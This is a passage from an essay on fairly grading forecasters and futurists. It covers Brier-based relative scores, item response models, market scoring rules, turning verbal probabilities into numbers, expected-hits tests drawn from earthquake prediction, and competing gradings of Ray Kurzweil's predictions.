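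Subtraction assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. On ForecastBench's market questions, when the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 higher. The average forecaster therefore gains about 0.03 relative to the market from answering a harder question. Dominus calculates that this barely affects the comparison with human forecasters, because they happened to have a fairly balanced mix of questions, but a futurist who specialises in highly uncertain topics could benefit a good deal.

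Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published the result as a *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and someone who always says 50% scores about 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* described the index as strictly proper. A reader objected that for a single question the index reduces to the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, which is not proper, and the institute conceded the point. Taking the square root of everyone's average still leaves the ranking unchanged.

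The index can also change when the forecasts don't. A group of top human forecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and their Brier score on market questions has stayed 0.0173 better than the market's. But their published index on those questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because the adjustment adds back the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which had risen. The difference from the market is therefore a better measure for comparing scores from different dates.

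### Item response models

Examiners face much the same problem when pupils take different versions of a test. Their solution, item response theory, gives each question two properties. *Difficulty*, in this theory, is not the distance from a baseline forecast but the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *Discrimination* is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If θ is the person's ability, *b* the difficulty and *a* the discrimination, a common version is

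probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>).

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1. If its discrimination is 2, a person with an ability of 2 answers correctly 88% of the time and a person with an ability of 0 only 12%. If its discrimination is 0.2, those figures are 55% and 45%, so the answer is very weak evidence of either person's ability. The model estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination together and gives more weight to the questions that discriminate well.

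Forecasts are probabilities rather than right or wrong answers, so item response theory needs adapting. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues converted the probability given to the actual outcome to an unbounded scale. They modelled the result as the question's easiness, which changes as the deadline approaches, plus the forecaster's ability multiplied by a weight for that question. Bo and colleagues instead rounded each forecast to one of six values and modelled the chance of getting each possible Brier score. They estimated ability from a sum of the forecaster's Brier scores, each weighted by how well the question distinguishes better forecasters from worse ones (its discrimination).

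Both teams tested their models on forecasts from 241 members of the Good Judgment Project who had answered nearly all the questions. Merkle and colleagues estimated the ability of some forecasters from ten forecasts each, then estimated it again from 66 others. Over 20 repetitions, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 under the item response model, 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for raw ones. Each correlation compares a measure only with itself, so the model's higher figure shows that its estimates were more consistent, but not necessarily that they were a better guide to accuracy.

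In a harder test, Bo and colleagues used estimates from the first three years of the tournament to predict the Brier scores of 130 people in the fourth. Their model explained 39% of the variation, a simple average of past Brier scores explained 37%, and the model from Merkle and colleagues explained 7%. Their model's advantage over the simple average was tiny, but it might be larger among people who answered few of the same questions. These 130 people had answered nearly all the questions, which left little for a model to correct.

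The earlier model probably did poorly partly because of how it treats confident mistakes. Merkle and colleagues found that it penalised these mistakes only lightly and favoured people willing to take risks, and they considered this appealing. They also acknowledged that their ability estimate is not proper. A forecaster who knew that this model would decide the ranking might therefore have reason to exaggerate. Bo and colleagues built the Brier score into their model partly to judge forecasters by the rule they had been told about.

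Item response models can also undervalue bold predictions. Bo and colleagues' model fitted badly on 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed, but on only 7 of the 120 where it held. The badly fitting questions tended to have low discrimination, so they counted for little in the forecasters' scores. That is sensible if the people who got them right were lucky, but a forecaster with a talent for foreseeing change would lose credit for those predictions. Before relying on such a model, a grader should check how much weight it gives to questions where the status quo changed.

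### Choosing and skipping questions

A forecaster's choice of questions may itself be evidence of ability, though all these methods treat it as a nuisance. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) extended their item response model to use both the forecasts and data on which questions each person chose. They compared it with a simpler model and found that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, a pattern the extended model could use to estimate ability.

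That result concerns the number of questions people choose, not their difficulty, so people may still favour easy ones. The direction of influence is also unclear. Good forecasters may be more diligent, or people who see good scores may be more inclined to carry on. The link may also be modest. In Bo and colleagues' data, ability estimates from the first three years explained only about 10% of the variation in how many questions people answered in the fourth.

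Skipping can also be a sign of good judgment. Atanasov and Himmelstein's possible signs of skill include how often a person skips impossible questions, which have no correct answer. So a grader can't assume that a forecaster who skipped a question would have forecast it badly.

Relative scores remove the advantage of choosing questions that are easy for everyone, but a forecaster can still answer only those where the crowd seems wrong, much as Caplan picks his bets. Suppose X answers 100 questions with an average peer score of +5, while Y answers only the ten most promising and averages +20. Y has the higher average, but X has the higher total, 500 to 200. Metaculus ranks people in tournaments by their total and gives zero for a skipped question, so a forecaster who skips a question gives up the points they could have expected to gain on it. ForecastBench lists an AI system only if it answered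 at least 95% of the questions, and it fills in the missing forecasts at 50%.

Neither rule is fair to a futurist who never agreed to answer a list of questions. For a book, it is better to report the average gain with the number of claims and the range of subjects. A high average on ten claims about rockets supports a narrower conclusion than a slightly lower average on a hundred claims across many subjects.

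Item response models usually assume that missing answers are missing at random. Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters and deleted up to 80% of their answers. The correlation between true and estimated ability fell from 0.97 to 0.88 when the deletions were random, and to 0.85 when they depended on the forecaster's expertise. These results are reassuring about missing answers in general, but deleting answers based on overall expertise doesn't test what happens when people skip the particular questions they expect to get wrong.

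### Paying only for improvements

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to score forecasters that gives no credit for copying. Under his *market scoring rule*, each question has one public probability that anyone can change. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced. With the log score, this difference is the log gain from the last section, with the previous forecast as the baseline.

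Suppose the organiser opens a question at 5% and four people come along in turn:

| | Changes the probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | from 5% to 20% | +2.00 | −0.25 |
| Second | from 20% to 40% | +1.00 | −0.42 |
| Third | leaves it at 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | from 40% to 30% | −0.42 | +0.22 |
| Total | from 5% to 30% | +2.58 | −0.44 |

The third person repeated the consensus and gets nothing. A person who makes only one change does best by being honest, as with any gain over a fixed baseline, but someone who plans to come back might do better by misleading the others first and then correcting them. The intermediate steps cancel in the total, so the organiser awards points only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. With an opening probability of 5%, that improvement cannot exceed 4.3 bits.

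The rule measures what a person added to public knowledge, which is not quite the same as skill. The third person would score nothing even if they had worked out the 40% independently, because they arrived late. The first person scores two bits partly because the organiser's opening guess was poor. This looks unfair on a single question, but over many questions people who often have something to add will score higher, and those who have nothing to add can stay out without penalty.

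A grader can use the same idea on old predictions. If five experts published probabilities for the same event in different years, the grader can sort the forecasts by date and score each against the one before it. A pundit who repeated in 1995 what everyone had accepted by 1990 would score close to zero.

### Weak opponents, late forecasts and missing links

A relative score depends on the comparison group. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens gets a peer score of +47 among people who said 50%, but −12 among people who said 90%. The average peer score on any question is zero by definition, so it can't show whether a site's forecasters are excellent or poor as a group. A two-way model can correct for differences in skill between two groups if some people took part in both.

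Even forecasts on the same question are hard to compare if they were made at different times. If one person gives the eventual winner of an election a 60% chance a year ahead and another gives 90% the day before, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, but the first forecast may have taken more skill. In the item response model that allowed for timing, all but one of the questions became easier as the deadline approached. The obvious solution is to compare each forecast with others' forecasts at the time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the preceding 11 forecasts, each by a different person.

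Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole life of the question and counts the time before their first forecast as zero. Someone who holds a forecast worth +30 for the second half therefore gets +15. If a question resolves early, the remaining days also count as zero. This prevents people from exploiting questions that can end early only with a "yes", such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the average stopped at the landing, people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Their early forecasts would make up most of the average if the landing came soon, but only a small part if it never came.

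The most serious failure occurs when no chain of shared questions connects two groups of forecasters. Suppose some analysts forecast only car companies and others only telecoms companies. In a two-way model, adding 0.10 to the difficulty of every car question and subtracting 0.10 from every car analyst's term leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether cars are hard to forecast or the car analysts are good at it. Bo and colleagues write that an item response model can solve this problem, but it does so by assuming that both groups come from the same population of forecasters. This assumes something about how the groups' skill compares, which is what the grader wanted to find out. Merkle and colleagues, in an earlier paper, are more cautious. They say that people's questions must overlap, and suggest giving newcomers some practice questions that everybody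 has answered.

One link is enough to calculate a comparison, but the result is then fragile. In the opening example, C's 0.40 on question 3 is the only evidence of how hard that question was. If C had scored 0.30 there, B's average lead over C would drop from 0.07 to 0.02, barely more than A's lead of 0.015. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a related objection to the comparison of people with AI systems. The people answered one fixed set of questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering others, so the comparison is an extrapolation that depends on the adjustment.

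### A futurist of 1964

Suppose a futurist published a book of predictions in 1964 and no other forecaster in the study addressed the same events. The grader then has no crowd score to subtract from the futurist's score, and no statistical model can make up for the lack of shared questions. The grader can still make a comparison possible by finding someone outside the study who answered the same questions, or by getting someone to answer them now.

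Contemporary surveys are the best place to look. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in which panels of experts estimated when dozens of scientific and technological developments would arrive. If the futurist and the panels both dated the same development, and the wording matches closely, they share a question. The panels can then serve as C, at least for other forecasters who addressed some of the same developments.

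For claims that no survey covered, the grader can have the same raters estimate baselines for several authors' predictions, using documents from the period. The grader then compares the authors by their average gain over these baselines instead of by a relative score. Using the same raters for every author distorts the ranking less than using different raters for each, because the raters' errors will tend to affect all the authors in the same direction. The dated language models described earlier can't replace these raters yet, because none has a cut-off in the 1960s.

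The baselines still need to be fairly accurate. Suppose the futurist made 20 claims and 8 came true. If the raters gave every claim a 10% chance, the baseline's average Brier score would be 0.33, and if they gave every claim 30% it would be 0.25. The futurist's Brier score is the same either way, so the choice of baseline changes the gain by 0.08, which is more than B's lead over C.

Even perfect baselines would not make different periods fully comparable, because some periods leave more room for improvement than others. When informed people already predict fairly well, even the best forecaster can beat them only slightly. A futurist who beat the experts of 1964 by 0.10 may therefore have been no more skilful than one who beat the experts of 1990 by 0.05. A grader can report how much each beat the informed opinion of the day without claiming to know which was more skilful.

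## Scoring predictions made without probabilities

The Brier and log scores require a probability, which most old predictions lack. A grader can still translate the forecaster's words into probabilities, count hits separately for easy and hard claims, or compare the number of hits with the number expected from the baselines.

### Turning words into numbers

In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* that intelligence analysts should use a few expressions of odds consistently. Official bodies have since published scales that assign probabilities to such expressions, but the scales differ slightly. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. Futurists never agreed to use any of these scales, so a grader needs to know what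 people mean by such words when nobody has defined them.

On average, people agree fairly well on what probability words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, which found that populations broadly agreed on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" the notable exception. Individual answers vary far more. Collins's *How likely is “likely”?* describes a survey in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". Experts agree no better. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. Some of them may have thought that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche was high. Similarly, a writer who calls a Mars landing "likely" may mean a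 much lower probability than one who calls a recession "likely".

An average reading is therefore reasonable for a large set of forecasts by many authors, but a grader usually has one author, who could have meant any probability in the range. The choice of reading can change the score a lot. Suppose a forecaster called an event "likely", the baseline was 50%, and the event didn't happen. If "likely" means 55%, the Brier gain is −0.05. If it means 90%, the gain is −0.56.

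The most important word is "will". Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, found it over 700 times in the key judgments of these American intelligence reports, far more often than any other word expressing probability. It literally means 100%, but readers don't take it that way. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, gave readers 14 documents on international politics and asked what probability each implied for particular events. One document stated flatly that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for members of Iraq's former ruling party. Three readers put the implied chance of this continuing at 90%, 95% and 70%.

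Lehner and colleagues extracted 237 events in this way and averaged the readers' numbers. Other raters, who had not seen the documents, judged whether each event had happened. The readers' numbers were fairly consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.70), although one reader averaged 71% and another 62%. The raters reached a judgment on 187 events. Across the probability levels, the share of these events that happened differed from the implied probability by an average of 11 percentage points. At the 90% level, 41 of 51 events happened. A grader could reasonably treat an unqualified "will" in this kind of document as about 85% or 90%, and a careful grader would also rescore at 70%.

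Most of the readers worked years after the events, so hindsight could have influenced them. Lehner and colleagues checked this with three documents that people read before the outcomes were known, and the accuracy figures were no worse. That is encouraging, but three documents are few, and they were not the same ones that were read later. Using a language model as the reader carries a similar risk, because its training data usually includes the outcomes of old predictions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work showing that a model's interpretation of a probability word shifts with how likely the model itself rates the statement to be true.

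A claim that something "may" happen is not worth converting into a probability, and Luu left out the ones in a book by the physicist Michio Kaku.

### Counting hits by difficulty

The second option is for the grader to sort the claims into groups such as easy, medium and hard before looking up the outcomes, then report how many in each group came true. This requires no probabilities from the forecaster and only rough ones from the grader.

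A single nationwide hit rate for a Japanese method of earthquake prediction would have combined easy predictions with much harder ones. *Evaluation of the Kushida Method of short-term earthquake prediction* reports that 70% of the method's predictions for an area south of Tokyo succeeded during a swarm of earthquakes in the summer of 2000. A random prediction there would have succeeded 30% of the time over the previous decade, and probably much more often during the swarm, so the 70% could have been luck. In most of the rest of Japan, a random prediction would have succeeded less than about 5% of the time, and the paper concludes that the method's successes in areas such as western Japan were clearly better than chance.

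Grouping claims by baseline also shows differences that a total hides. Suppose two people each make ten claims with a baseline of 90% and ten with a baseline of 10%, and each gets ten right. One has nine easy hits and one hard one, exactly as the baselines predict. The other has six easy hits and four hard ones. Luck alone would produce four or more hard hits only 1.3% of the time, and six or fewer easy hits equally rarely. The second person seems to know something about unlikely events and to be careless about likely ones. The drawback of grouping is that the groups soon become very small, and three hard claims provide very little evidence about a forecaster.

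### Hits against expectation

The third option uses all the claims at once. If claim *i* has a baseline of *b*<sub>i</sub> and the claims are independent, then someone who knows no more than the baseline should expect

expected hits = sum of *b*<sub>i</sub>

standard deviation = √(sum of *b*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>)).

The grader then works out how often luck alone would produce at least as many hits as the forecaster got. Seismologists have used this test for decades. Jackson recommended in a 1996 paper that this frequency be estimated by simulation, according to *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008). A spreadsheet can now run the simulation in a few seconds.

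For the ten easy and ten hard claims, the expected number of hits is 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 10, so ten hits are no evidence of skill. Each claim adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the variance, so the standard deviation is √1.8, or about 1.3. Twelve or more hits would happen by luck 12% of the time, thirteen or more 3% of the time, and fourteen or more 0.5% of the time. Fourteen hits, a hit rate of 70%, is therefore fairly good evidence that the forecaster knew something.

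Someone who makes twenty claims, all with a baseline of 90%, can expect eighteen hits without any skill and will get all twenty right 12% of the time. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of skill, because it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected eighteen. A 90% hit rate on these claims is no evidence of skill, even though it is much higher than the other forecaster's 70%.

These verdicts depend on the baselines, which are the weakest part of the exercise. Here are the same twenty claims with different ones:

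| Baseline of the easy claims | Baseline of the hard claims | Expected hits | Standard deviation | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 8.5 | 1.4 | 24% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 1.3 | 66% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20% | 11.5 | 1.4 | 93% | 8% |
| 95% | 30% | 12.5 | 1.6 | 98% | 26% |

Fourteen hits go from being overwhelming evidence to hardly any, almost entirely because of the baselines for the hard claims. If the grader treated every easy claim as a certainty and left the hard ones at 10%, the chance of fourteen or more hits would rise only from 0.5% to 1.3%. Graders should therefore research mostly the baselines for the hard claims, and report the result under at least two sets of baselines.

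### Twenty-nine earthquake alarms

In *Risk and return*, Zechar and Zhuang (2010) graded 29 real alarms issued by a method called Reverse Tracing of Precursors. Each alarm predicted a large earthquake in a certain area, usually within nine months. The method gave no probabilities and never predicted that an area would stay quiet. Zechar and Zhuang used past earthquake rates to set baselines, which ranged from 1% to 29%.

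Four of the alarms were disputed. The memo for one used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake" and gave no time window. Another came out after the earthquake it was supposed to predict, because of a delay in the data. Adding up the baselines in their table gives these totals:

| Reading | Alarms | Expected hits | Actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: disputed alarms count as hits | 29 | 2.3 | 6 |
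| Strict: three disputed alarms dropped, one counted as a miss | 26 | 1.9 | 2 |

Luck would produce six or more hits about 2% of the time, and two hits on average. The case for the method therefore depends entirely on four announcements that nobody had worded or timed properly.

Zechar and Zhuang treated each alarm as a one-credit bet at fair odds instead of using the plain count. A miss loses the credit, and a hit at baseline *b* earns (1 − *b*)/*b* credits. A hit at 10% therefore earns 9 credits and a hit at 90% earns 0.11, and someone with no skill should break even. The alarms gained 84.4 credits on the loose reading and lost 4.15 on the strict one. Fair odds reward difficult hits more, as a grader would want, but two of the disputed alarms, with baselines of 2.3% and 2.6%, supplied 80 of the 84 credits on the loose reading. If the first of those baselines had really been 4.5%, that alarm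 would have earned 21 credits instead of 43.

Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, criticise the approach for this reason. They show that the choice of weights, the way the grader divides up the predictions, and errors in the baselines can each shift the verdict in either direction. They trust the plain count of hits more and consider any statistical verdict on so few earthquakes premature. Few futurists have even 29 gradable predictions, so the plain count is the safer main result for them as well. The fair-odds total is still worth printing next to it, because a large difference between the two means that one or two long shots account for much of the score.

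### Do bold forecasters deserve leniency?

People often defend forecasters like Kurzweil by saying that a low hit rate is respectable if the predictions were daring. This defense has some merit. Four hits out of twenty is only 20%, but if each prediction had a 5% baseline chance of coming true, a forecaster would get at least four right by luck just 1.6% of the time.

Scorers go wrong when they apply leniency for wild predictions to the forecaster instead of the claim. Luu imagines one forecaster who makes 40 boring bets and gets 7 right, and another who makes 40 boring bets and 22 wild ones and also gets 7 right, all of them boring. Luu says the second forecaster shouldn't get credit for a decent record just because some of the bets were wild.

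The expected-hits test gives the same result and shows where the defence goes wrong. Suppose the boring bets had baselines of 90% and the wild ones 5%. The first forecaster should have had 36 hits and fell short by 29. The second should have had 37.1 and fell short by 30.1. The 22 wild misses add only 1.1 hits to the second forecaster's shortfall because the test already allows for their low odds. Someone with no skill would miss all 22 about a third of the time. The rest of the shortfall comes from the boring bets, 33 of which failed, and boldness doesn't explain those failures.

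Luu made up the numbers, but seven hits out of 40 would be about four standard deviations below the expected number even at a baseline of 50%, which allows for the bets being less safe than they looked, as 33 failures might suggest. Luu uses the example because Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the dull ones, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse. Before crediting a forecaster for boldness, graders should check that some of the bold claims came true. A cruder version of this check is the ratio of impressive hits to embarrassing misses, which graders could apply to writers like Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

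### Predictions that came true late

Luu also mentions a better argument for leniency, which is that a person whose bold predictions all come true ten years late would lose every bet but would still have told people something useful about the future. Whether lateness matters depends on the purpose of the date.

Sometimes a prediction that comes true late should get no credit. In a bet, both sides have agreed on the deadline, so Caplan's opponent on the European Union lost even though Britain left only 30 days late. A late prediction should also get no credit if its whole point was urgency. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and a reader deciding what to do about food aid needed to know whether that decade was right. The same rule applies if the event was almost sure to happen eventually, because the prediction was then informative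 only about the date.

An author who moves the date has made a new prediction, and the old one counts as a miss. Ehrlich later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". Kurzweil's 2001 claim about life expectancy was due by 2011, but by 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, so the deadline had moved 18 years in the 15 years since he made the claim. It is misleading to call a prediction like that late, because it isn't getting any closer to coming true.

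The total can also depend on how the scorer treats small timing errors. In the passage Luu quotes, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis gave Kurzweil a score of 86% by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score is 78%.

If the author was really estimating a date, the grader can avoid the argument by scoring the date as a quantity. The simplest score is the number of years between the predicted date and the actual one, compared with the same error for the date that informed contemporaries expected. Suppose a writer in 1990 expected some technology in 2010, specialists expected it in 2030, and the grader is working in 2026:

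| The technology arrives | Writer's error | Specialists' error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 years | 18 years |
| 2018 | 8 years | 12 years |
| 2024 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Not yet | 16 years so far | 0 so far |

The writer missed the deadline in every row but still beat the specialists in the first two, because any arrival before 2020 was closer to the writer's date than to theirs. A prediction can therefore be called "late but useful" if it misses its deadline but comes closer than the specialists' prediction. Graders have similarly measured the pace of events against the AI 2027 scenario.

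A forecaster who gives a spread of dates needs a more general score. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score:

∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. In effect, the grader computes a Brier score for every possible deadline and adds them up. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster gives a single date, the score is the error in years.

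Leaving out events that haven't happened yet would make forecasters who predicted things too early look better than they are, because their worst misses are still pending. To include these events, *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposes a version of the score that remains proper and penalises only the probability the forecaster placed before the cut-off. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows that a related score also works when the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give a general method of converting the forecast into a forecast of what the grader will be able to observe by the cut-off, and then applying an ordinary proper score.

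Measuring the error in years doesn't suit a prediction worded as "by 2010", which sets a deadline. If the technology arrived in 1995, the author was right, and it would be unfair to record an error of 15 years. Before looking up the outcome, the grader has to decide from the text whether the author meant a specific date or a deadline.

### Predictions that rest on one idea

The expected-hits test assumes that the claims are independent, and for futurists they rarely are. Luu found that the worst forecasters tended to apply one or two ideas, or "big hammers", to every subject. Kurzweil's was accelerating growth, and Kaku's was quantum physics. In 1997 Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 and fibre optics to survive, which Luu attributes to Kaku's belief that only fibre optics depend on quantum effects. When dozens of predictions rest on the same idea, they succeed or fail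 together.

When predictions depend on one another, the expected number of hits stays the same, but extreme totals become much more common. Suppose all ten hard claims in the earlier example follow from one idea that has a 10% chance of being right. They then all come true or all fail, and the chance of fourteen or more hits rises from 0.5% to 10%.

Most cases are less extreme. If *n* claims have the same baseline and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the record is about as informative as a smaller number of independent claims:

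effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twenty claims with a correlation of 0.1 give a grader about as much information as seven independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.3 they give about as much as three. Adding more claims doesn't help much, because the effective number of independent claims can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a book's thousand predictions give a grader less information than ten independent ones would.

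This keeps forecasters from getting too much blame as well as too much credit. An author whose thirty failed predictions all follow from one mistaken belief may still be reliable on other subjects.

A grader can't estimate the correlation between claims from a single person's record, so has to rely on judgment. Before looking up outcomes, the grader can group the claims that would fail together if a given idea were wrong. The claims in each group can then share one point, and the grader can report the verdict with and without the grouping. If grouping reduces fourteen hits out of twenty to two successful ideas out of three, it leaves little data for a test.

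A rule that involves no insight can also appear to beat luck when the events themselves are linked. Luen and Stark invented one such rule: whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more occurs, predict another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. They applied it to the world's earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, then shuffled the times of the earthquakes to see how well the same predictions would do by luck. The rule predicted about 5% of the earthquakes, and would do that well by luck less than 0.1% of the time. It passed the test because earthquakes cluster, and shuffling their times broke up the clusters.

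Technologies cluster too, so a writer who sees one gadget succeed and predicts a dozen similar ones will beat baselines that treat each gadget separately. Luen and Stark advise comparing the forecaster with a simple rule applied to the same events, as one would judge a meteorologist against the rule that tomorrow will be like today. For a futurist, the rule could be that existing trends continue.

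### What a list of hits cannot show

The biggest problem with predictions made without probabilities is that we can't measure their calibration. If fourteen of twenty claims come true, an author who was privately 70% sure of each was perfectly calibrated and one who was 99% sure was very overconfident, but both could have written the same book.

Converting words to probabilities does not solve this problem. The figures from Lehner and colleagues describe how well calibrated the documents were as readers understood them. If readers take "will" to mean 90% and 90% of the events happen, the document looks perfectly calibrated, even if its author meant 60% and was far too cautious. This measure is useful because readers act on what they understand, but it is weak evidence of the author's judgment.

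Predictions made without probabilities also don't show which claims the forecaster was surest of. If fourteen of twenty predictions came true, a forecaster who would have given 95% to those fourteen and 55% to the six misses knew much more than one who would have given 80% to all twenty.

Forecasters also face no penalty for what they fail to mention. Half of the 14 large earthquakes in Zechar and Zhuang's regions, including the one at L'Aquila in 2009, fell outside every alarm. Zechar and Zhuang argue that issuing no alarm is not the same as predicting no earthquake, and that a grader who treated it that way would have to invent the boundaries of each unstated forecast. They are probably right, but this means a futurist who wrote about the year 2000 without mentioning computer networks loses nothing for the omission.

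## The gradings of Kurzweil and of professional technology forecasts

Published gradings of Ray Kurzweil's predictions range from 86% correct, by his own count, to 7%, by Luu's. In 2013 and 2020, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published three gradings by volunteers that fall between those figures.

| Grader | Predictions | Share counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
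| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's first volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same set | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers of 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% mostly cover different predictions. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, found through a link in an article that repeated the 86% claim. About three fifths of the entries were for 2019. Kurzweil's count can't include those, because Armstrong quoted it in 2013. The predictions for 2019 were made twenty years ahead instead of ten, and they were much less accurate.

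Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 score 44 to 56 points lower when other people judge them than when he does, the largest drop in the table. Much of the gap probably comes from how he interprets his own wording. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's first set of results, noticed that he counted a multicore processor as more than one computer. He also seemed to call a product "common" once people could buy it, regardless of its price or how few people bought it.

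Luu, by contrast, graded very strictly. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Kurzweil had also predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. Luu conceded that this was technically true but declined to score it because raw calculation speed is a poor measure of a computer. The objection is fair, but the exclusion removed a likely hit. Adding three more predictions that Luu thought could arguably be included would make the score 7 out of 62, or 11%.

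### Armstrong's volunteers

For the first grading, Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine people took part, and one of them rated the whole set. They marked 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, working through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, marking 57% false or weakly false and only 30% true or weakly true, 12 points lower than the first group.

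In the second, larger grading, 34 volunteers rated 105 predictions for 2019, and 24 of them rated every one. Of all the ratings, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false". The raters all agreed on only five predictions, which they called false. These included three-dimensional images in routine phone calls and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

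Neither grading measured difficulty. In the second, described in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong explicitly told raters to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so they were to count a prediction that people will breathe oxygen as true. This is the right way to establish what happened, because it keeps difficulty out of the grade, but somebody then has to estimate difficulty separately, and nobody did.

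The prediction with the best average rating, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but an informed person would surely have given it at least a 95% chance. The second-best prediction, at 1.4, deserves more credit. Kurzweil wrote that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that databases would still record almost everything they did.

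### Three out of 105

Luu distrusts Armstrong's pooled votes because volunteers could skip predictions. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and rounded to the nearest grade. Only 3 of the 105 predictions then came out as "true", so Luu puts the strict hit rate at about 3%, not 12%.

Skipping can't explain much of that difference. The volunteers supplied 86% of the ratings they could have given, and they received the predictions in random order. Only four people skipped predictions instead of working down the list, and Armstrong found that excluding them left the results the same to two significant figures. The objection is stronger against the grading for 2009, where Luu counted 506 ratings for 172 predictions, or about three per prediction.

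The 3% is so low mainly because averaging pulls grades towards the middle. Suppose 70% of raters call a prediction true, 20% weakly true and 10% false. The average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true", although most raters called it true. Averaging has the same effect at the other end of the scale, where half of all the votes were "false" but only 32 predictions, or 30%, had an average that rounded to "false". The other 70 fell in between. Reading 3% true as 97% false is therefore misleading. A clearer figure would be the share of predictions that more than half of the raters called true or weakly true.

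Karnofsky takes a more favourable view. In a passage that Luu quotes, he calls Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He compares true and weakly true ratings with false and weakly false ones. Leaving out undecided ratings, 48% of the ratings for 2009 and 27% of those for 2019 are true or weakly true. His best argument is that people didn't pick Kurzweil's record because it looked good afterwards, since Kurzweil became famous for being interesting at the time, not for having been proved right.

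Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up by counting weakly true predictions as true when they are false as written. The complaint is reasonable, but a stricter hit rate wouldn't settle whether Kurzweil has skill. About 25 of his 105 predictions for 2019, or 24%, came true. That would be a good result if informed people in 1999 would have given the predictions an average chance of 15%, and so expected about 16 to come true, but a poor one if they would have given them 35%.

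Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, because the predictions weren't yes-or-no questions. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the answer was that it was a "subjective impression" and that the predictions were too varied for a base rate. Another reader, who had read the book in high school when it came out, remembered marking in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. One teenager's notes would be a weak baseline, but better than a subjective impression because they were written before the outcomes.

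### Whether the hits were the safe ones

Luu's most damaging observation is that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull. Another example is the prediction that machine translation would be of "much higher quality" in 2019 than in 1999, which did not require a theory of accelerating change. Kurzweil's bolder claims, such as the one about lifespan, relied on the theory and failed.

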